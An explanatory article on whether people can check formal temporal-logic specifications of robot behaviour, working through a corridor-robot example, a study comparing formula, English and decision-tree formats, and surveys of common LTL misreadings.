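# How well people can check formal specifications of agent behaviour, and which formats help

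## What a reviewer of a specification has to judge

A formal specification is a precise statement, usually in logic, of which behaviours a system may and must show. Roboticists write them for autonomous agents. A specification might require a delivery robot to reach a loading bay within a minute and to stay at least two metres from people the whole time. Formal methods is the field that specifies and checks systems with mathematical logic. Some of its tools take a specification and prove that a finished system obeys it, while others use the specification to build a system that obeys it. *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), for example, presents a method that turns formulas into controllers for robot missions.

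None of these tools can check whether the specification is the one its author should have written. A person has to judge that, and may be shown a formula, English text, a decision tree or sample behaviours. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) points out that papers on robot learning and planning often call formal specifications human-interpretable. But people have done poorly when researchers tested that claim.

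### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system obeys its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification captures what people intend. In its systems engineering handbook, NASA phrases these as two questions about a finished product: "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) apply the same distinction, taken from an IEEE software standard, to robots and describe validation as an inherently human-centred process.

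A machine proof shows only that a program meets its specification. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who wants a program that sorts a list, and writes a specification that requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this requirement, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. A verifier will accept this program because it checks the code against the specification and has no access to the original request.

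Serious software can also pass verification with a fault that its specification doesn't rule out. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI coding agents write security software and prove it against specifications, with 49,280 proof obligations. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. Every proof passed and the opening handshake succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The specification didn't include the order of the fields, so the prover couldn't check it. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes an earlier study of three verified distributed systems, in which researchers used a small patch to switch off the protection against handling a request twice, and the patched system still passed verification.

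A mistake in an agent's specification can carry over directly into the agent's behaviour. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, notes that a synthesis tool given a well-formed but wrong formula will produce a system that does exactly what the formula requires.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that more logic cannot close the gap between what people require of a program, which is informal, and the program itself, which is formal. Somebody has to get from one to the other, and that step must be informal. This argument has held up, although much of their wider attack on program verification has dated, because they doubted that anyone could verify a system that does real work. If a reviewer writes the intent down as a second formula, a machine can check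 whether every behaviour that satisfies the specification also satisfies that formula, but someone still has to judge whether the second formula is right. Adding further formulas only repeats the problem, so a person eventually has to make the judgement. For this reason, Lahiri (2026) holds in *Intent Formalization* that a specification has no oracle for its correctness other than the user.

The method in *DafnyCert* can automatically certify that a specification is strong, meaning that it allows at most one output for each input. A reviewer still has to judge whether that output is the wanted one. The method also suits programs better than robots, because robot designers usually want to leave the choice of route open.

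### Four operators

Most experiments on how people review agent specifications use one of two temporal logics, which describe what happens over time. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes measured quantities such as speed or position, and attaches an explicit time interval to each operator. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a sequence of states without specifying clock times.

| Written | Name | Holds at time t when |
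|---|---|---|
| G[a,b] p | always (STL) | p holds at every time from t+a to t+b |
| F[a,b] p | eventually (STL) | p holds at least once from t+a to t+b |
| X p | next (LTL) | p holds at step t+1 |
| p U q | until (LTL) | q holds at some step from t onwards, and p holds at every step from t until just before it |

G and F stand for "globally" and "finally"; many papers write □ and ◇ instead. The sign ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". Intervals include both endpoints. A trajectory, which logicians call a trace, is one complete course of behaviour over time. It satisfies a formula when the formula holds at time 0.

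Operators can sit inside one another, and then an inner interval starts counting from the moment the outer operator has picked out. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give this example for a car:

G[0,30]( speed > 100 ⇒ G[0,40]( rpm > 4000 ) )

One formula requires that whenever the speed is above 100 during the first 30 seconds, the engine stays above 4000 revolutions per minute for the next 40 seconds. If the car is above 100 at second 30, the engine requirement lasts until second 70, although the number 70 does not appear in the formula.

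In LTL, G and F have no interval and apply to the whole rest of the trace. An until formula holds only if its right-hand side is true at some point. For example, a robot that keeps its gripper closed forever but never reaches the shelf violates "gripper closed U at shelf". A robot that starts at the shelf satisfies the formula immediately, whatever its gripper does. Standard LTL uses infinite traces. Greenman and colleagues explain that in the variant for finite traces, X p is false at the last state because there is no next state.

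### A robot in a corridor

A corridor has six cells, numbered 0 to 5. A robot starts at home, in cell 0, and at each step either stays put or moves to a neighbouring cell. Its run lasts ten steps, so a trajectory is a list of eleven positions. The owner wants it to visit a flag in cell 3, then be home by step 10, and never enter cell 5. "Home by step 10" here means that the robot stands in cell 0 at some step after the visit and no later than step 10; it may wander off again afterwards. (The English phrase could also mean that the robot is at home when step 10 comes, so even this toy intent needed a decision before anyone could formalise it.)

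An engineer writes x for the robot's position and proposes:

F[0,6](x = 3) ∧ F[0,10](x = 0) ∧ G[0,10](x ≤ 4)

Each part seems to match a phrase of the request. The robot reaches the flag within six steps, it is home within ten, and it stays out of cell 5. Now consider a robot that walks to the flag and parks there:

0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3

The robot is in cell 3 at step 3, which satisfies the flag clause, and it never goes above cell 4. It is in cell 0 at step 0, which is within the allowed range of 0 to 10, so the home clause holds too. The trajectory therefore satisfies the whole formula, even though the robot never returns home. The engineer thought of F[0,10](x = 0) as "gets back home", but it only requires the robot to be in cell 0 at some step in that range, and nothing in the formula requires that step to come after the flag visit. Since every run starts in cell 0, the home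 clause excludes no trajectory.

People with training in logic write such idle requirements too. For the request that a vehicle's speed v should go over 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and stay there for 20, Dokhanchi and colleagues received this answer from someone with a background in formal logic:

F[0,30]( v > 100 ⇒ G[0,20]( v > 100 ) )

No car can violate this requirement. If the speed is at or below 100 at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication holds at that moment because its "if" part is false. Otherwise, the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, so the "then" part holds at time 0. A program can detect this from the formula alone. The corridor flaw is harder to detect that way, because F[0,10](x = 0) is a good requirement for a robot that does not start at x = 0.

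To repair the corridor specification, the engineer can put the return inside the visit:

F[0,6]( x = 3 ∧ F[0,4](x = 0) ) ∧ G[0,10](x ≤ 4)

In any trajectory that satisfies this formula, the robot is at the flag at some step t, no later than 6. The inner interval counts from t, so the robot is at home at some step between t and t+4. That step comes after t, because the robot cannot be in cells 3 and 0 at once, and it comes no later than 6 + 4 = 10. The last clause keeps the robot out of cell 5, so every trajectory that satisfies the formula meets the intent. The parked robot correctly fails the formula because it is at the flag from step 3 onwards and never gets home after that.

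The repair has a cost. Consider a robot that dawdles on the way back:

0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0

The owner asked for this, but the repaired formula forbids it, because the robot takes seven steps to get home from the flag and the formula allows four. The formula also forbids a run in which the robot first reaches the flag at step 7 and goes straight home. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. By these definitions, the repaired formula is complete but unsound. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well language models write specifications for programs, also treats over-specification as a separate failure from leaving too much open.

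Wider intervals would let the dawdler through:

F[0,10]( x = 3 ∧ F[0,10](x = 0) ) ∧ G[0,10](x ≤ 4)

Whether this is right depends on what happens at the end of a run. Dokhanchi and colleagues use a definition that cuts off any interval at the end of the trajectory, so if the run ends at step 10, the formula matches the intent exactly. If the robot keeps going, it could reach the flag at step 10 and come home at step 20 without breaking the formula.

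The corridor is small enough to count every case. The robot has 16,213 possible ten-step trajectories, and 759 of them meet the intent.

| Specification | Trajectories allowed | Allowed, but against the intent | Forbidden, though intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,080 | 4,370 | 49 |
| Repair | 499 | 0 | 260 |
| Repair with wider intervals, run ends at step 10 | 759 | 0 | 0 |

About six in seven of the trajectories that the original formula allows are failures. The counting also shows that the last clause of the first repair, G[0,10](x ≤ 4), is redundant, because a robot that reaches cell 3 by step 6 and gets home within four steps has no time to reach cell 5 in a ten-step run. To see this, a reviewer needs the start cell and the movement rule as well as the formula, and has to do some arithmetic.

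### The flaw in three formats

A format is the way one and the same specification is shown to a person. Siu and colleagues compared raw formulas with two alternatives. In their text format, English words replace the symbols, each proposition gets its own line, and indentation marks nesting. In their tree format, the propositions become the nodes of a decision tree. The original corridor formula comes out in indented English roughly like this:

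```
All of the following are true:
    At some step from 0 to 6:
        the robot is in cell 3
    At some step from 0 to 10:
        the robot is in cell 0
    At every step from 0 to 10:
        the robot is in cell 4 or lower
```

And as a decision tree:

```
Is the robot in cell 3 at some step from 0 to 6?
├─ no:  forbidden
└─ yes: Is the robot in cell 0 at some step from 0 to 10?
        ├─ no:  forbidden
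        └─ yes: Is the robot in cell 4 or lower
                at every step from 0 to 10?
                ├─ no:  forbidden
                └─ yes: allowed
```

Both translations are correct, so they allow the same 5,080 trajectories as the formula, including the parked robot's. The English version can be read without knowing what F means, but it may make the flaw easier to miss, since readers who see "cell 3" and then "cell 0" further down the page will tend to assume that the robot visits them in that order. The tree has the same problem, because the order of its questions is unrelated to the order of events. But the tree also contains a visible clue, since no trajectory can take the "no" branch under the question about cell 0, where the robot starts. Readers who check which trajectories would end up in each branch will find this one empty, provided they remember the start position.

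### Three review tasks

Studies of how well people understand specifications have given participants quite different tasks, and it matters which task a result comes from. Three of these tasks follow, in order of how much the reviewer has to consider.

**Restating** a formula means putting it into English. In an example from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), the formula is "not F(not x1)" and an acceptable answer is "x1 is always true". Greenman and colleagues regard this as similar to what a person does when deciding whether a specification is correct. Restating is part of that task, but a reviewer could restate the corridor formula accurately ("it's in cell 3 at some point in the first six steps, in cell 0 at some point in the first ten, and never above 4") and still wrongly approve it, because restating doesn't involve comparing the formula with what was intended.

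In **trace matching**, the reviewer decides whether one trajectory satisfies a formula. *Little Tricky Logic* has an example with the formula X(x or y) and a trace in which x holds in every state. The trace satisfies the formula because x holds in the second state. Checking each clause against the relevant steps and combining the results is mechanical, and software called a runtime monitor can do it. As before, the task doesn't involve the intent behind the formula. A reviewer can correctly say that the parked robot satisfies the original corridor formula without noticing that this reveals a problem with the formula.

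**Validation** brings in both the intent and all the other trajectories. Write φ for the specification. The reviewer has to decide whether this is true:

for every trajectory the robot can produce, if it satisfies φ, then it satisfies the intent.

Siu and colleagues use this standard in their capture-the-flag game, where a specification is valid only if every plan that satisfies it wins. They argue that this is closer to practice than trace matching, since an operator is more likely to check a robot's rules than to go through its possible trajectories one at a time. The standard catches a specification that allows too much but not one that allows too little, so the first corridor repair passes despite its 260 missing trajectories.

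Because the statement begins with "for every", the answers "invalid" and "valid" need very different support. A single counterexample, a trajectory that satisfies the specification and violates the intent, is enough for "invalid". Hurley and colleagues liken producing one to a proof by contradiction. Good examples never add up to "valid" in the same way, short of listing every trajectory. Suppose the engineer takes the version with the wider intervals, for a run that ends at step 10, and forgets the clause about cell 5. The formula now allows 760 trajectories. Of these, 759 are exactly what the owner wants, and one is not:

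0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0

A reviewer could look at hundreds of allowed trajectories without coming across it. To justify the answer "valid", the reviewer needs an argument that covers all cases at once, like the one above about the step t.

Reviewers can miss counterexamples even when they are common. Most of the trajectories that the original specification allows are counterexamples, so a few drawn at random would almost certainly expose the flaw. But a reviewer who makes up examples pictures a robot that is trying to do the job, which goes to the flag and comes back, and every such robot satisfies the formula. To find the parked robot, the reviewer has to picture one that does no more than the formula requires.

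### When no trajectory satisfies the specification

Under the logical form of validation, a specification that no trajectory can satisfy counts as valid. Suppose the engineer tightens the deadline and asks for F[0,2](x = 3). The robot cannot cover three cells in two steps, so no trajectory satisfies the specification. The statement "every trajectory that satisfies it meets the intent" is then true, because no satisfying trajectory exists to make it false. Such a specification is not valid in the ordinary sense, so Siu and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of invalid specification and give reviewers a separate answer for it, that no plan can meet the specification.

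To show that a formula is unsatisfiable, a reviewer has to establish that no trajectory satisfies it, whereas one satisfying trajectory is enough to show that it can be satisfied. Software can do some of this checking. *LTLGuard* (2026) uses a satisfiability checker for LTL that either returns a trace satisfying the formula or reports that none exists and gives a smaller set of requirements that already contradict each other. Such a checker would catch the contradiction if an engineer required both a visit to cell 5 and a position of at most 4 throughout. It would pass F[0,2](x = 3) unless someone had also given it the rule about moving one cell at a time, since nothing in the formula stops a robot from jumping from cell 0 to cell 3.

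## The experiment that compared formula, text and tree

Researchers who call formal specifications interpretable rarely explain why. Siu and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning, which is that every symbol and number in a formula has a defined meaning and the formula is short enough to read. The usual contrast is with a deep neural network, which has a huge number of parameters, most of them meaningless on their own.

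Papers differ in how strongly they claim that temporal logic is interpretable. In *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019) had two robots cook and serve hot dogs according to a temporal logic specification. They call their specification language easily interpretable because it is so close to plain English. In *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, Camacho and McIlraith (2019) more cautiously start from the premise that LTL is more interpretable than automata, which express the same rules as diagrams of states and transitions. They point out that non-experts use LTL widely, and that a formula reads almost like English once "eventually" replaces F and "always" replaces G. In *Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data using Efficient Enumerative Techniques*, Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh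 and colleagues (2019) describe STL as human-interpretable, and their program for learning formulas from data tries short formulas before long ones.

Camacho and McIlraith's own example is "Eventually at-home", which anyone can read. Siu and colleagues quote something less friendly, a formula that a learning program produced (¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or"):

(A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ C), where

- A = G[470,491](z < 1.69)
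- B = G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31)
- C = F[473,491](y < 10.54)

The formula means that if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, then v_y has to stay at 3.31 or above from 473 to 490. Otherwise, y has to be below 10.54 at some time between 473 and 491. A reader can look up every symbol and still have little idea which behaviours the formula allows, let alone whether those are the right ones.

### How often anyone had tested the claim

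Siu and colleagues first searched Web of Science, a database of academic papers, for work from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with a word such as "interpretable" or "explainable". The search returned 38 papers, and 25 of them claimed that people can interpret formal specifications.

The procedure for scoring the 25 papers came from *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017), which had argued that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves and not for users. Three papers cited social science to support their approach. None built the cited work into its algorithm, and none tested its specifications on anyone other than its authors.

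Twenty-five papers is a small sample. If they were drawn at random from a larger literature, up to about 11% of the papers in that literature could include human tests and the sample could plausibly contain none. Even 11% would be low for the neighbouring field of explainable AI. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five evaluated its method with users. At that rate, the chance of finding no human tests in 25 papers would be about 0.4% (0.8²⁵). The two surveys chose their papers differently, so this comparison is rough.

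Suh and colleagues, including Siu, also ran a much larger audit. They collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found a human study in 128 of them, or 0.7%. This figure is probably too low, because they only examined the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and their search terms didn't cover the common phrase "user study". They argue that even if their search had missed nine out of ten studies, the rate would only rise to 7%.

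### The capture-the-flag task

Siu and colleagues then ran the test they had found missing. They recruited 62 adults from an MIT pool of volunteers from the general public and by emailing formal methods research groups other than their own. Participants rated their familiarity with formal methods on a five-point scale. The researchers lowered a rating if the participant's comments showed that they had misunderstood the question, for example by taking everyday arithmetic for formal logic. They never raised a rating. They counted the 13 people at 4 or above as familiar and the other 49 as unfamiliar.

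Participants first read the rules of the game, an explanation of STL notation and instructions for reading decision trees. They also answered practice questions in all three formats and received feedback after each one. Each person then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60.

Each case showed participants a starting position on a grid and a specification for the blue team's plans. Blue wins by reaching a flag and bringing it back to its home region while avoiding the red agents. Red agents appeared only in some cases and never moved. The specification was written as a raw formula, as indented English or as a decision tree. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could meet it, or that it was invalid because some plan that met it would lose. They rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale.

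The specifications were small, with 17 to 49 symbols and syntax trees (diagrams that show which operator contains which) two to four levels deep. Siu told MIT News (2023) that none was longer than a paragraph of text and that any real system would need much longer ones.

Participants earned $5 for finishing and $0.67 for each correct answer, and the top scorer got another $25. Siu and colleagues expected accuracy and confidence to be higher among participants with more familiarity or more education, for simpler specifications, and for any format other than the raw formula.

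### A score of 45%

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people. To find which factors were associated with correct answers, Siu and colleagues used logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how several factors together change the odds of a correct answer. They then ran separate tests on the significant factors.

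| Factor | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Format | Not significant |
| Nesting depth and number of symbols | Not significant, with a slight trend towards more errors on complex specifications |
| Age | Not significant |
| Familiarity with formal methods | Significant; rank correlation with the score ρ = 0.279 |
| Education | Significant in the regression (p = 0.014) but not in the follow-up test (p = 0.079) |
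| Whether the specification was in fact valid | Significant; more right than wrong answers on valid cases (d = 0.82), more wrong than right where the specification allowed a loss (d = −1.12) |

(The letter d stands for Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention 0.8 counts as large.)

Picking one of the three answers at random would score 33%, and always answering "valid" would score about 50%, because half of the 60 specifications were valid. The participants' average, which has a margin of error of about five points either way, was clearly better than random guessing but no better than approving everything without reading it. Leaving the top prize aside, someone who approved everything would also have earned about a dollar more than the average participant.

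The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, though. Half of the cases were invalid, and for these they had to pick the right kind of invalidity. A participant who rejected a bad specification because "no plan can meet it", when some plans met it and lost, got no credit. In practice that reviewer would still have stopped a bad specification, although they might have tried to fix the wrong thing. So people probably told valid from invalid specifications somewhat more often than 45% of the time. Siu and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers were mix-ups of this kind, so we can't tell how much more often.

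Scores also varied widely between participants. If everyone had the same 45% chance of getting each case right, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 2.7 questions, but the actual figure was 6.1. Some participants were evidently much better at the task than others, or tried much harder.

Familiarity with formal methods explains only a small part of this, since a rank correlation of 0.279 accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ranking. The regression probably overstates the effect, with a p-value below 0.001, compared with 0.019 for the correlation. As Siu and colleagues describe the regression, it has no term for the individual participant, so it treats all 1,860 answers as independent. But each person gave 30 of those answers, and their familiarity and schooling are the same in all 30. The tests that use one score per person are more trustworthy, and they show a modest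 effect of familiarity and an uncertain effect of education.

### Why people approved bad specifications

The specifications themselves had the largest effects in the experiment. People were mostly right when a specification was valid and mostly wrong when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to call a specification valid whether or not it is. The published text doesn't report separate percentages for the valid and invalid halves, but if accuracy on the valid half was above 50%, the overall average of 45% means that accuracy on the invalid half was below about 41%.

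Participants could produce this pattern with very little understanding. Someone could ignore the specifications, answer "valid" 80% of the time and split the remaining answers evenly between the two kinds of "invalid". They would be right on 80% of the valid cases and 10% of the invalid ones, or 45% overall. The real participants can't all have done this, because familiarity made a difference and the scores varied more than such guessing would produce. But the example shows that high accuracy on valid specifications is not evidence that anyone understood them.

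Siu and colleagues offer two main explanations. One is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on the first option that seems good enough. On this account, participants answer "valid" once they find a winning plan that meets the specification, without checking what other plans it allows. A reviewer who did this would approve the original corridor formula.

The other explanation is that negative information takes more mental effort. Peter Wason found in 1959 that people take longer to process negative statements than positive ones, and people tend to avoid mental effort. Siu and colleagues connect this with status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are.

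The two accounts predict different results on the specifications that no plan could meet. Participants who search for one winning plan should do fairly well on these cases because they won't find one, while participants who are generally reluctant to say "no" should do badly. Siu and colleagues report tests for the valid cases and for those that allowed a loss, but not for the cases without a plan, so their published results can't distinguish between the two accounts. They lean towards satisficing because the error rate was so high where a loss was possible.

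The payment scheme may have contributed too. Approving a bad specification cost a participant the same 67 cents as rejecting a good one, whereas with a real robot the first mistake is usually much worse. "Valid" was also the best guess for a participant who had no idea about a case but suspected that around half were valid, because the other half was split between two answers. Siu and colleagues mention that participants had no sense of how often specifications in this game were valid, and suggest that future experiments might penalise errors instead of only rewarding correct answers.

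Experts may lean the same way, since familiar and unfamiliar participants chose the three answers in similar proportions. The biggest gap was in how often they answered that no plan could meet the specification (p = 0.025), but it missed the stricter threshold of 0.017 that Siu and colleagues used because they ran three tests. With 13 people in one group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

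It isn't clear how general the bias is. Siu and colleagues saw a similar bias when they reanalysed survey data on LTL, but Hurley and colleagues did not find it in their 2024 follow-up, where participants had only two answers to choose from. Siu and colleagues think that, if the bias is real, it might help to show reviewers several specifications and ask which one is valid, because reviewers then can't simply agree.

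### How large a difference between formats could have gone unnoticed

Siu told MIT News that accuracy was around 45% "regardless of the presentation type". The paper doesn't give the accuracy or the number of cases for each format. It reports that format was not a significant factor (p > 0.05). This can mean that the formats work equally well, or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

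A rough power calculation estimates the smallest difference the experiment could have detected, assuming that each participant saw about 10 cases in each format and that accuracy was close to 50%.

1. With 10 cases, one person's score in one format has a random error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 16 percentage points.
2. The difference between that person's scores in two formats has an error of 16 × √2, or about 22 points.
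3. Averaged over 62 people, the error shrinks to 22 / √62, or about 2.8 points.
4. To have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the usual 5% level, a true difference has to be about 2.8 times the error. That makes it about 8 points.

If text had raised accuracy from 45% to 50%, this experiment would more likely than not have missed it. Detecting a 3-point difference would take more than 400 participants under the same assumptions.

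Eight points is also optimistic, because it ignores the possibility that one format happened to get easier cases. If each of the 60 cases appeared in only one format, with 20 cases per format, and difficulty varied between cases with a standard deviation of 15 points, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect would be about 15 points.

Even on the pessimistic assumptions, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a large difference, such as the tree or the English text raising reviewers' scores to 70%. It is therefore good evidence that rewriting a formula as indented English or as a tree doesn't solve the problem, but it provides hardly any evidence about which of the three formats a designer should choose.

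The result also suggests that unfamiliar notation was not the main reason for the low scores. Many participants had never seen STL before, and some commented that the symbols held them back. But the text format has no symbols to learn, so it should have improved scores a lot if notation had been the main obstacle. Siu and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and add that participants who already knew formal methods also had trouble. Text could still help newcomers more than experts, but the experiment had only thirteen experts, too few to test this.

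The result for complexity is also limited because all the specifications were short. The experiment compared small ones with slightly larger ones, so it can't show what happens with the long specifications of a working robot. The two measures may also miss what makes a specification hard to judge. The original corridor formula and its first repair contain the same operators and the same number of conditions. The repair is nested more deeply, but it is the flat original that lets the robot park at the flag. A program that prefers short formulas, like the one by Mohammadinejad and colleagues, can't distinguish the two by symbol count.

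### Confidence and preference

Participants were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.005), with an effect size of d = 0.09. At that size, one randomly chosen participant's average confidence on correct answers would be higher than another's average on wrong answers only about 53% of the time.

In the unfamiliar group, confidence differed slightly between right and wrong answers (d = 0.123). The 13 familiar participants were highly confident throughout, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The group is too small to prove that experts' confidence is unrelated to whether they are right. Still, they scored only slightly better than novices and were far more confident. A team that gave a second review only to the specifications its experts felt unsure about would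 let many bad ones through.

Participants' preferences were also misleading, because there was no detectable difference in accuracy between the formats. When participants rated the formats at the end, they tended to favour text, although the differences were small. Several wrote that it helped to have the meaning of the symbols spelled out, and that text was closer to natural language. Some thought the tree was the hardest of the three formats, while others thought it was the easiest.

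Suh and colleagues complain that in many of the human evaluations of interpretability they reviewed, researchers asked little more than whether people found a method explainable, or which of two explanations they found more explainable. Text would have ranked first in this experiment if it had relied on such a questionnaire.

### What the result applies to

Siu and colleagues do not treat 45% as an estimate of how well people check real robots. The task was new to everyone, including the experts, who usually work with specifications at a higher level and rarely check them by hand. Most participants had no training in formal methods, and no one risked losing a job or damaging a machine. Practice and higher stakes might well improve performance. But real specifications are much longer, and most robot owners could not state an intent as clear as "win the game".

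The experiment also did not test Camacho and McIlraith's premise that LTL is more interpretable than automata, since Siu and colleagues used neither. Temporal logic could be easier to read than the alternatives and still be too hard to use for validation. The experiment does contradict the stronger idea that a person can read a short specification, in any of these three formats, and reliably tell whether it does what they want. Siu and colleagues ask their field to stop claiming in general terms that formal specifications are interpretable, and to say who can use them for what, with evidence.

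Recent papers still describe temporal logic as interpretable. *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics* (2025) presents STL as a foundation for interpretable classification. Its planned evaluation compares the method with other classifiers on a public archive of more than 140 data sets and involves no human readers. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) calls temporal logics "compact and interpretable" but warns that non-experts easily make mistakes when they write them. Its method fits Siu's findings better than its claim of interpretability does, because the user never has to judge a formula. The program picks example runs that one candidate formula allows and another rules out, and the user only accepts or rejects them.

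No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison of formula, text and tree. The closest thing to a contrary result is in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), where people with no training in logic used an interface to ask about a driving agent's behaviour. The interface turned their questions into temporal logic queries, and participants did very well at both writing and interpreting them. Their task was much easier than validation, because a query describes behaviour that the user wants to see, and one matching example answers it. Some participants also ignored the constraints that a query placed on the agent's behaviour. This leads to a misread clip when someone is interpreting a query, but a reviewer who does the same in validation may skip the constraint that is wrong.

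## Surveys of how people misread temporal formulas

Siu and colleagues recorded whether participants approved the right specifications, but a wrong approval doesn't show what someone thought the formula meant. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues had studied how people interpret such formulas. Two of them had attended a talk on robot planning in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, though some of the audience knew the logic.

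The study distinguishes mistakes from misconceptions. A mistake is any wrong answer, including one caused by a misclick. A misconception is a wrong idea about what the logic means, so it tends to produce the same error repeatedly.

### Four rounds of questions

In the first round (2020), 90 students in an applied logic course at a US university wrote questions for one another and answered them. Software chose which question each student saw next, favouring those that had already caused disagreement. Experts who write tests tend to overlook what learners find hard, and this method reduces that problem. The answers suggested 15 possible misconceptions, and the later rounds tested them.

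Those rounds used three tasks: restating a formula in English, writing a formula for an English sentence, and trace matching. The 57 students in round 2 came from the next year's course and were given 19 questions about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The 29 researchers in round 3 had used LTL before, and most worked in formal methods. Each answered nine questions drawn at random from the same pool. The 11 students in round 4 thought aloud while they answered questions about a locomotive.

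Two of the researchers sorted the wrong answers by the misconception behind them. They labelled small batches separately, compared their labels and revised their code book 18 times. Their agreement on a final batch of 28 formulas reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Round | Respondents | Wrong: formula to English | Wrong: English to formula | Trace matching: errors traced to a misconception |
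|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 students | 23% | 47% | 12% |
| 3 | 29 researchers | 15% | 28% | 3% |
| 4 | 11 students, interviewed | 24% | 47% | 14% |

(The last column comes from dividing the published error counts by the number of answers. It leaves out any errors that nobody could explain.)

In every round, participants made errors about twice as often when writing formulas as when restating them. The researchers did better than the students at both tasks, but they gave only 87 restatements and 58 formulas in total. Their advantage in writing is probably real, but chance could explain their advantage in restating.

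These percentages aren't estimates of how often people misread an ordinary formula. Greenman and colleagues picked the questions that had exposed the most misconceptions in the first round, which pushes the error rates up. But the formulas were very short, and a reviewer of a real specification has to read many longer ones.

### The main misconceptions

The table shows four ways to misread a formula. In the traces, R means the red light is on, B means the blue light is on, and a dash means both are off. The last state of each trace repeats forever.

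| Misconception | Formula | Misread as | Trace that exposes it | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak "until" | red U blue | Red stays on until blue comes on, or forever if blue never does | R, R, R | Violates |
| Exclusive "until" | red U blue | Red has to go off when blue comes on | R, R, RB | Satisfies |
| Assumed "always" | red ⇒ X X X red | Whenever red is on, it is on again three steps later | –, R, – | Satisfies |
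| Assumed "eventually" | red | Red comes on at some point | –, R, R | Violates |

The weak "until" misreading was especially common. About half of the round 2 students, 9 of the 11 interviewed students and two of the researchers made it. People misread the third formula in the table because it only concerns the first state. If red is off in that state, the formula is true whatever red does later.

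People also leave operators out. The request "whenever red is on, blue is on then or at some later point" is G(red ⇒ F blue) in LTL. Someone who forgets the "always" writes red ⇒ F blue, which allows the trace –, R, – even though blue never follows red. Someone who forgets the "eventually" writes G(red ⇒ blue), which forbids the valid trace R, B, –. A missing "always" was the most common error in the writing questions, and each of those questions had at least one answer with that error.

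A further misconception concerns what "eventually" picks out. For "the red light is on in exactly one state", four of the researchers' answers assumed that F finds the first state in which red is on, as in this formula:

F( red ∧ X G ¬red )

The trace R, –, R, – satisfies it, because F may pick the second red state and ignore the first. A correct version has to rule out earlier red states explicitly:

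(¬red) U ( red ∧ X G ¬red )

Fifteen students made the same error, and Greenman and colleagues also found the assumption in a published robotics paper.

Reviewers who think a formula is stricter than it is may approve a specification because of a requirement that isn't in it. They can make this mistake by assuming an extra "always", an exclusive "until" or an "eventually" that stops at the first chance. Reading "until" as weak makes the formula seem looser than it is, so a reviewer is more likely to reject a good specification or add a clause it doesn't need.

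Specialists who study these errors also make them. Any trace that starts with red off satisfies G(red) U (¬red), because an "until" holds immediately if its right-hand side is already true, but *Little Tricky Logic* describes this common wrong answer as unsatisfiable. Its code book also lists F(x) as a wrong answer where (¬x) U x was expected, although the two formulas are equivalent, because if x is ever true, it is false at every step before the first time it is true.

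### How a correct restatement can hide a misreading

Many people would translate "red U green" into English as "red is on until green is on". Greenman and colleagues point out that such an answer provides little insight, because it only swaps the symbol for a word. Someone who misreads "until" as weak or exclusive would write the same sentence. The researchers added trace matching to the later rounds partly for this reason. A trace in which green never comes on distinguishes the weak reading from the correct one, and a trace in which red stays on while green is on does the same for the exclusive reading.

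The English word "until" contributes to the confusion because it can have two meanings. In *Eventually, Understanding*, a March 2026 talk, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues compare two sentences about a robot. If the robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full, it may still be at the dock afterwards. If its motor is always on until it reaches the destination, most people would expect the motor to stop on arrival. LTL's "until" has only the first meaning, so "motor on U at destination" allows the motor to keep running after the robot arrives.

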